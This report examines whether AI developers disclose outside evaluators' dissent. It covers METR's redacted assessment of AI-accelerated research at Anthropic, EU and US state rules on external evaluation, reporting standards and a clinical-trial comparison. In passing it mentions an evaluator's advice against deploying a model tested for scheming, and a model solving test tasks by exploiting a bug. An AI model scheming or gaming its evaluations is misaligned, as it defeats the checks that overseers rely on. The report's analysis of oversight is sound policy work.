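For the assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

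METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

The most visible support comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew before. Bot Mutiny reports these results:

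| Estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The main result implies that Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. The confidence interval excludes 1 (no acceleration), but it covers only the uncertainty within one method. The range across methods is wider, and a value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

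METR offered two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was and would count against the estimate of 2. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would leave the estimate of 2 mostly intact.

The evidence for the estimate also has limits. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of it involves tasks with clear answers. A model could be improving twice as fast at those tasks but more slowly at messier work. Lorica also points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

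Some of the private data that Anthropic did release changed what outsiders could conclude. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. That argument no longer works once the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Adding the recent internal models also raised the AECI estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. Had Anthropic redacted those scores as well, outsiders would have had good grounds to doubt METR's conclusion.

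METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this guess substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result.

METR's "twice" does not show that Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was wrong, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic described how much faster its research went with AI than it would have gone without it. METR compared the current growth of model capabilities with their growth in an earlier period, whatever the cause. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. That is below 2, but the difference is well within METR's uncertainty. METR's better evidence against the August wording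 is the private version of the August report.

### Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold

Some readers thought the assessment had settled whether Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and the policy, it looked as if the company already had. Mowshowitz quoted her on 9 November.

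A day later, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 (the document a US company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets the threshold if it either observes or expects the speed-up. Anthropic based its statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

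Anthropic and Cotra agreed that the company had reached the threshold, but apparently for different reasons. Anthropic's reason does not answer METR's criticism of the August report, because a company can expect future models to cross a threshold in November and still maintain that its July models had not. Someone who knew only that METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold, and that Anthropic later announced it had met one, would therefore wrongly conclude that Anthropic had conceded METR's point.

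The basis is still reasonable, because a threshold that counts expected progress gives a company time to act before the progress happens, and Anthropic could have waited for clearer observations. But its later comments make the distinction between observed and expected progress look weaker. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, wrote to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, mentioned both the estimate that progress was around twice as fast as before and the estimate that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

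Those estimates describe the present. If Anthropic broadly accepts them, its reason for saying that it has not yet observed enough acceleration may be that AI's own contribution is slightly below 2, that scores on well-specified tasks overstate progress, or that the estimates are too uncertain to count as an observation. Any of these reasons would be defensible, but outsiders cannot tell which one Anthropic has in mind, and they would probably need the redacted evidence to judge it.

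### How METR marked the missing evidence

METR opened its assessment by disclosing the extent of the redactions and Anthropic's reason for them. A table further down lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR wrote that every redaction important to its conclusions is either listed in this table or described at the relevant point in the text. It also warned that readers have to rely on its judgment.

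This is a large improvement on the Frontier Risk Report, where METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant, so readers could take an opening statement that mentioned none to mean that nothing had been removed. Here, the first paragraph makes clear that readers are not seeing the main evidence. The table also lets them weigh each conclusion by how much of its support is visible. It can't do this perfectly, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed.

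The growth in AECI scores is among the conclusions with the most visible support, since readers can see the estimate, the interval and how much the answer depends on the method. They can see very little of the support for the conclusion about bottlenecks. METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding is only as reliable as METR's search for obstacles, and readers cannot check whether METR considered, say, a shortage of computing power for experiments and had good grounds for dismissing it. Yet this conclusion matters more to governments than the growth rate does, because it is about what will happen next.

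METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about what it showed. Another expert who saw all of it might have reached an estimate nearer 1.3 or nearer 3. According to Brinsa, "most" of the METR staff on the project judged the rate to be about twice as fast, which suggests that the team was not unanimous.

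METR is therefore asking readers to trust its interpretation as well as its honesty, which Cotra had hoped to avoid. In September she wrote that outside scientists would generally have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Her example was METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR had not published its prompts or code, but Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could, which is not true of the November assessment.

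Publishing evidence also lets outsiders judge an evaluator's work. Cotra argued that if evaluators published only a high-level judgment, it would be hard to tell whether they had done a good job, and easier for companies to hire friendly evaluators. METR's assessment provides more than a high-level judgment, including its methods and a good deal of data, but the part that would best show the quality of METR's work is largely missing.

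There is some indirect evidence that METR based its conclusion on the data rather than on its expectations. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A finding is more credible when the evaluator did not expect it. Mowshowitz also takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence supports a stronger case than the public evidence does. That is plausible, because METR called the redacted evidence the most informative. But informative evidence can also make people less certain, and some of what Anthropic removed may explain why METR's range is so wide.

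### Testing Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is easy to believe for much of what METR saw. According to a passage from METR that Mowshowitz quotes, the material included metrics on pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), the computing power used in each area, and forecasts of a future model's results. A competitor who knew how Anthropic divided its computing power, and what results it got, could avoid expensive experiments. If fast progress is dangerous, helping other developers speed up would work against the purpose of a safety assessment.

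The reason for redaction applies less clearly to the analysis of bottlenecks. Details of how Anthropic got around a bottleneck could help a competitor, but METR might be able to leave those out and still explain in general terms which bottlenecks it considered and why it dismissed them. METR may have tried this and failed, since it found some redactions difficult even to describe.

A second test is whether Anthropic used its redaction right to protect its reputation, and the evidence mostly suggests it did not. It let METR publish that the July models had plausibly crossed a threshold, that the private report's conclusions were less certain than the public report's, and that most of the key evidence was missing. A company that wanted mainly to avoid embarrassment would have redacted those statements first. Anthropic also let METR publish the estimate of twofold progress, but this is weaker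 evidence of restraint because a company preparing to sell shares might want investors to see it.

Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, because companies find it difficult to share detailed information privately and mostly learn about each other's work from public documents. Her argument conflicts with Anthropic's reason less than it first seems to, because her examples are practical challenges such as alignment training and monitoring. A developer could publish detailed evidence about those and still keep its methods for faster progress secret. An assessment of acceleration is a particularly hard case, because evidence that a company is progressing quickly often also shows how it is doing so.

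On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Faisal (2026) writes in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Anthropic could instead explain each redaction individually. Either response would have let the committee judge whether the redactions matched the reason given for them.

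White repeated that the omitted information could accelerate other developers and added that it was "highly commercially sensitive". She refused to provide it or the full report, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Keeping information from competitors can benefit the public by slowing a dangerous race, but it can also help Anthropic stay ahead, which mainly benefits Anthropic. Because the same redaction can do both, outsiders cannot tell from the redactions alone which motive decided a close case. Anthropic's statement that it broadly agrees with METR carries some weight because the company has seen all the evidence, but only a little because it is also the party under assessment.

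Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a second letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this did not rule out giving it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also thought White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

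On the narrower point, Byrne has the better argument. A committee of MPs does not train AI models, so showing it the report would not speed up any developer's work unless the report leaked. A leak is a real risk, and Anthropic could reasonably want conditions on who reads the report and where. But White did not raise that risk in her letter, and the reason she gave was what competitors would learn. Committee members might also struggle to interpret training metrics that METR and Anthropic were unsure about, although they could take expert advice.

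Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report at all. He endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would compel Anthropic to comply, though it might also make developers more reluctant to let evaluators write down what they find. Byrne has so far only requested a confidential copy, and he gave Anthropic until 11 December to provide it.

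## What laws, codes and reporting standards require

No current law expressly requires a developer to disclose that an external evaluator disagreed with it. The closest thing to such a requirement is one question in STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting test results. Byrne had to write to Anthropic to ask for METR's unredacted report, but developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give a regulator their own safety reports without redactions. Illinois will soon require an outside audit every year.

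| Instrument | Does it require outside evaluation? | What must the developer publish or hand over? | Must it disclose disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with two exceptions | Evaluators' available reports to the regulator; at most a summary of its own report to the public | Not expressly, but the regulator may find it in the evaluators' reports |
| California's SB 53 | No | A summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders were involved | No |
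| New York's RAISE Act | No | The same as in California | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, an annual compliance audit from 2028 | The same as in California, plus the auditor's report with redactions | Only if the auditor finds a material breach of the Act's main section |
| White House Accord | Companies agreed to hire auditors | The announced deadlines do not cover publication | The announced deadlines do not cover this |
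| STREAM | No | Details of chemical and biological tests | Yes, if it is notable and about interpreting the results |
| Evaluation Cards | No | Nothing; the tool collects published scores | No, but the tool flags scores that differ |

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models, such as GPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. Its Safety and Security chapter is for the most advanced of these models. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the chapter to comply with their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting state in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

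Developers that sign must have independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves, with two exceptions. A model is exempt if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. A developer is also exempt if it looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

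The second exception might be easier to use than it looks, because an evaluator that needs confidential commercial information qualifies only if it has agreed to protect that information. A developer could propose very strict secrecy terms and treat an evaluator that rejects them as unqualified, although the regulator might not accept this.

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management, and is free from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions". It is unclear whether an evaluator can meet this definition if the developer can veto publication, because the veto applies, strictly speaking, to publishing conclusions rather than reaching them.

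The Code also requires that evaluators have enough time, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. METR had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5, and the UK AI Security Institute had three for Claude Opus 4.6. These examples suggest that common practice falls well short of what the drafters intended, but they don't show that Anthropic breached the Code, since it may have relied on other tests to comply.

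The developer must then write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. On external evaluators, the report must include:

- why the developer chose them, or why it had none
- what access and other resources it gave them, unless they tell the AI Office directly
- whether and how their input informed the decision to go ahead
- any available reports by them, for example as links

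The third item comes closest to a duty to disclose disagreement. If an evaluator advised against release, as Apollo did with the early version of Claude Opus 4, the developer would have to explain what part that advice played in its decision. But it could formally comply by writing that it considered the evaluator's input alongside other evidence.

The evaluators' own reports are a better safeguard, because the AI Office can read the objection in the evaluator's words. Under the Code, including a report does not imply that the developer endorses it, so a developer can pass on criticism without appearing to agree with it. The Code also lets evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. However, the developer only has to include reports that are available, and only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If its contract with the evaluator keeps the findings secret,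 the developer might argue that it has nothing to attach.

The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them, so it could notice if a developer was more confident in public than in the report. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late. Meanwhile, the developer must provide an interim version that explains why it went ahead. This version need not include the evaluators' reports, so the AI Office might not read a serious objection until three weeks after the launch.

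The public is entitled to much less information. Developers publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but the Code does not require it to mention external evaluators. Users might therefore not learn that an evaluator thought a model too dangerous to release, even if the regulator knew.

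The Code is stricter about what happens after release. Developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. A developer can delay or block publication for at most 30 business days after learning of a finding. Longer restrictions are allowed only in rare cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

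The rules for testing before release do not include this limit, even though a warning is most useful then. An evaluator could find a flaw before launch and be unable to publish it, then find it again through the free access and publish within about six weeks.

The developer must also revise its Model Report if a late finding gives it reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", and it must include a log of what changed and why. This requirement would presumably apply if an evaluator discovered that the developer's main test was faulty. However, the developer is the first to judge whether the finding is that serious, and a developer that rejects the criticism will tend to think it is not.

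### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), large developers must use the report to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. ZwillGen, another law firm, says a system card can serve as the transparency report.

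The requirement covers the extent of outsiders' involvement but not their conclusions. A developer could probably comply by writing that two organisations tested the model for a month. The developer might not need to name them, in which case xAI's reference to "third-party testing" of Grok 4 would be enough.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, requires identical transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that they must justify the redactions and keep records.

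Legislators in California and New York considered going further by requiring outside audits. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of SB 53 that required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The RAISE Act as introduced also required outside auditors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that both requirements were dropped.

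Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without strong third-party verification, officials may end up enforcing California's law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems likely, because an official who reads a system card with a one-sentence summary of an outside test can't easily tell that the evaluator objected to it.

### Illinois's annual audit

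Illinois became the third state with an AI safety law, and the first to require independent audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company whose models all stay below that computing threshold is exempt, however capable the models are.

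Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. For security, the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied with the Act's main section, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the audit's methods, disclose conflicts of interest and include the lead auditor's signature. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, alongside its own summary of the findings. The Act gives the company no veto, and readers can compare the auditor's text with the company's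 summary.

The audit's scope limits which disagreements it can reveal. Suppose a company's framework calls for extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability. An auditor who thinks the company set that level too high has found no breach, because the company may choose its own thresholds. But if the auditor thinks the model has reached the level and the company denies it, the company may have violated the Act by failing to follow its own framework. The auditor would probably have to report this as a deviation. METR and Anthropic's disagreement over the early warning threshold was of the second kind.

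Vague frameworks will make such findings less common, because an auditor can rarely show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found that vague wording made it hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

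The company, not the auditor, makes the redactions. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. In November, METR marked which redactions affected the conclusions, but the Act does not expressly let an auditor do this. The next year's audit may provide a check on the redactions, because the rules for them are in the section that auditors must examine.

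Illinois officials also initially receive the redacted report, which the company must send to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access to the report, the company may still make the permitted redactions. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one. The EU's AI Office has, at least formally, a much stronger right to unredacted documents.

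The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. For most developers, the embarrassment of publishing a critical audit would probably matter more than the fine.

### Misleading statements and omitted dissent

SB 315 also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. California's law contains a very similar ban. These bans could apply to a system card that omits an evaluator's dissent, but this is an interpretation, because the wording does not mention evaluators or dissent.

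In the invented case from earlier, only the evaluator thought the model had crossed the threshold for hacking. The developer would be making a false statement if it wrote that the evaluator had confirmed its conclusion. If it instead wrote that outside experts had tested the model and, in the next sentence, that the model was below the threshold, each sentence would be true. But most readers would still think the experts agreed, so a court could reasonably find the passage misleading.

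A developer that gave its own conclusion and omitted the evaluator's would be harder to act against, because the Illinois ban covers statements, whereas US securities rules expressly cover omissions that make a statement misleading. The developer would still have to disclose the extent of the evaluator's involvement in its transparency report, and that disclosure might create a false impression.

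The Act also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This should protect a developer that had serious grounds for rejecting the evaluator's result, for example because the model had solved some tasks by exploiting a bug. The exemption gives less protection to a misleading account of the evaluator's conclusion than to the developer's own conclusion, since a developer that has read the report knows what the evaluator concluded.

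Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" shows how difficult a real case could be. The statement left out the doubt expressed in the private version, but it matched the company's best guess, and a court might well find it reasonable. It is also unclear whether a claim about research speed concerns catastrophic risk, which the Illinois law defines narrowly as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A claim about a threshold in the company's framework might be easier to challenge under the ban on misleading people about compliance.

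Enforcement would depend on officials finding out about the dissent. Illinois's auditors could help, because the ban is in the section they audit and they can see internal documents. But a written objection would be useful evidence against a developer, so some developers might prefer that evaluators raise their concerns by phone. A clear duty to disclose dissent would reduce that incentive if it also covered spoken objections.

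### The White House Accord and bills in Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

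The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Those first contracts may settle what the auditors can see, what the companies can redact and whether anyone outside the companies will read the results. It would be better to agree on minimum terms for publication first, or at least to make the contracts easy to amend. Still, six large companies will hire auditors by the end of the year, much sooner than Illinois will require it, and the auditors will gain experience in the meantime.

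Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would give evaluations more force. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in what could follow from a worrying finding:

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. An evaluator's finding could lead the government to block a model, but would not show that the developer had broken a federal standard.
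- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The developer would then need to persuade the regulator, and an evaluator's unanswered objection could delay the launch.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would not need to stay on good terms with a developer to keep their access. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

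These powers would make it harder for a developer to ignore an evaluator, but they would not by themselves make disagreements public. A regulator could read an objection, accept the developer's answer and approve the model without publishing either. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so Illinois's audit reports would still be published.

### Voluntary reporting standards

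Researchers developed STREAM, a checklist for describing tests in system cards, in consultation with experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its first version covers only benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) about chemical and biological weapons risks. The last item is whether the report describes "any notable disagreements over results interpretation".

The item is useful because a developer that follows the checklist has to consider whether there was disagreement every time, so leaving out a dissent becomes deliberate. But the summary wording does not specify whose disagreements count, so a developer might mention a debate among its own staff and omit an evaluator's objection. The item also covers only disagreements about interpretation, so the developer could argue that it does not apply if the two sides got different scores or disagreed about whether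 to release the model.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to score the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, and all three authors then settled any differences. They invited the companies to object before finalising the scores.

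For 8 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the criterion fully, and for another 8, at least one met it partly. No card met the remaining 7, which included giving example questions, describing in full how the developer got the best performance out of the model, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Reporting on individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another, and the Gemini card never met more than 5 of 19.

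The criterion on stating what results would have changed the conclusion matters most for disagreements. If a developer commits in advance to treating six solved tasks as a sign of danger, and an evaluator finds that the model solves six, that result clearly contradicts a developer's conclusion that the model is not dangerous. Without such a commitment, the developer can respond that it always meant to weigh the evidence as a whole, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

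In one of the study's examples, a developer and an outside evaluator got different results. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, which suggested that o3 was no better. SecureBio later ran a harder version, in which a model has to pick every correct answer instead of just one, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio had not published its recommended method when OpenAI released the card, so OpenAI could hardly have mentioned it. But anyone who read only the card would have missed a real improvement in a potentially dangerous ability.

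The study is small and covers cards published before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already relatively open, so the average card at the time was probably worse, though they had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. STREAM's scope is a bigger limitation. The Claude Opus 4 card included Apollo's advice against deployment, one of the clearest published dissents, but Apollo was testing for scheming rather than biology, so Anthropic could have omitted the advice without lowering its STREAM score.

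AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers an earlier stage by setting minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, such as independence and access. Charnock and colleagues note that the forum has also outlined minimum conditions for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company. These standards complement reporting checklists, which are of little use if the evaluator never saw enough to form a view or signed a contract that keeps its view secret.

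*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can reveal some disagreements without anyone's cooperation. It gathers published scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and labels each score by whether the developer, a third party or both produced it. It also flags cases where different organisations report different scores for what should be the same measurement. If the developer in the invented case published its score of two and the evaluator published its score of six, the tool could flag the gap even if the developer never mentioned it.

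For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was usually nothing to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Many of these differences may come from different prompts or settings rather than errors. Even so, a single published score is weaker evidence than it looks. The tool can't detect disagreements about what a score means, which were the main subject of METR's reviews of Anthropic.

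*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, suggests a short form with a section for third-party risk assessments. The section gives the evaluator's name, the risk, the result and a link to the report. A reader could compare that result with the developer's, but the form has no space for the developer to say whether it agrees. In the sample forms for two small open models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3-4B, every entry in this section is marked "N.A."

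Dhar and colleagues also want developers to let others challenge their claims through a process with a submission form, a named team to respond, and published criteria and deadlines. This would help evaluators whose findings a card omitted or misdescribed. Confirmed findings should lead to corrections or further tests. But the developer would apparently decide which findings to confirm, so evaluators would still need the right to publish rejected challenges elsewhere.

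## Clinical trials and drug approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug must show that the drug works and is reasonably safe, and usually pays for the trials. It contracts doctors and university researchers, known as investigators, to recruit patients and give them either the drug or a comparison such as a placebo. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US, then checks the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

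Investigators or the regulator may read a trial's results less favourably than the drug company does, and the regulator's own staff may disagree with each other. AI developers and their evaluators are in a similar position, but medicine has dealt with the problem for much longer, and researchers have measured how much of the disagreement about drugs reached the public.

### Who may publish the results of a trial

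Before a trial begins, its organisers write a plan called a protocol, which often includes terms on who may publish the results. Journal readers rarely see protocols, but ethics committees must approve them, and three groups of researchers obtained protocols from these committees. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) studied Danish trials. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, studied trials in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, studied a newer sample of Danish trials.

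| Study | Sample | Trials in which the company had some control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 industry-initiated trials approved in 1994–95 | 40 (91%) |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 trials approved in 2004 | 41 (93%) |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 456 protocols from 2000–03 that mentioned a publication agreement | 393 (86%) |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 32 trials from 2012–13 with a company as the main or only sponsor | 29 (91%) |

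These percentages are easy to overstate, because "some control" can mean anything from a veto to a chance to comment. In half of the trials from 1994–95, the company either owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Kasenda and colleagues combined the right to block an article and the right to review it in their 86%, because the protocols were too ambiguous to separate the two. They also found 191 protocols that involved a company but mentioned no publication agreement. With those included, the 393 protocols behind the 86% make up 61% of all 647.

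The newer Danish study covered 42 trials in all, including ten that companies only partly supported. The company could delay publication in 21 of the 42, and investigators had to comply with its comments in 13. That requirement could have much the same effect as a formal veto if the company asked investigators to remove the main conclusion.

Companies have a good reason for some of these terms. Most of the trials ran at several hospitals, and a hospital that published its own patients' results early could mislead people with a small, unrepresentative sample. This justifies making investigators wait for the full results, but not making them accept the company's edits.

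Readers could seldom tell which terms applied. Kasenda and colleagues matched 268 protocols to published articles, and 197 of the articles (74%) did not mention the agreement. Another 25 articles suggested that their authors had been free to publish, but 18 of the corresponding protocols (72%) restricted them. METR's reviews of Anthropic were more transparent about this, because METR told readers when Anthropic could veto or redact them.

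It could also be unclear who had written an article. *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials* examined 44 Danish trials from 1994–95 and found no protocol or article that explicitly named the investigators as the writers.

Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the protocols, so they could not share their detailed data or give in-depth examples of the terms they criticised.

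### Antidepressants in the journals and at the FDA

None of these studies shows what companies did with their control. To find out how far published results differ from the full evidence, a researcher needs a list of all the trials, including unpublished ones. The FDA has such a list because companies must register with it every trial they intend to use to support an application. They must also specify their methods in advance and later hand over the raw data.

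Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used FDA reviews to check what journals had published about antidepressant trials. They searched for an article on each of 74 trials, which covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients.

| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article |
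|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Someone who read all the articles would have found that 48 of 51 trials (94%) were positive. According to the FDA, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive.

Each of the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA reported on a trial in which the drug had shown no significant benefit on the main outcome specified in the protocol. The articles instead presented some other, positive result as if it were the main one. Nine left out the original outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence. Readers could not have noticed the change without the protocol.

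The drugs still did better than placebo in the FDA's data, with an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. The average in the journals was 0.41, so doctors had reason to expect about a third more benefit than the full evidence supported.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had not submitted the missing trials or journals had rejected them, so the study doesn't prove that publication vetoes caused the bias. It does show that a set of articles can mislead readers when they can't see what is missing, and system cards have the same problem.

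### Trial registration and the journals' rules

In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial in a public database before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it. Anyone can then see that the trial took place and compare the outcome the researchers planned to measure with the one in the article. A 2007 US law required companies and universities to post the results of many trials on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal published them.

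The journals' international committee also recommends that investigators avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their ability to analyse, interpret and publish it. Several major journals require authors to disclose the sponsor's role, and editors may refuse an article if the sponsor controlled the right to publish.

Compliance has been patchy. *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017* found that only 41% of completed trials for that year's new drugs had results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It also cites an investigation of more than 4,700 studies that should have posted results. About a third had posted none, and fewer than half had posted them on time. The recommendation on contracts seems to have had even less effect. In the newest Danish sample, from more than seven years after the registration rule, 29 of 32 company-sponsored trials still restricted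 the investigators, although practice may have improved since.

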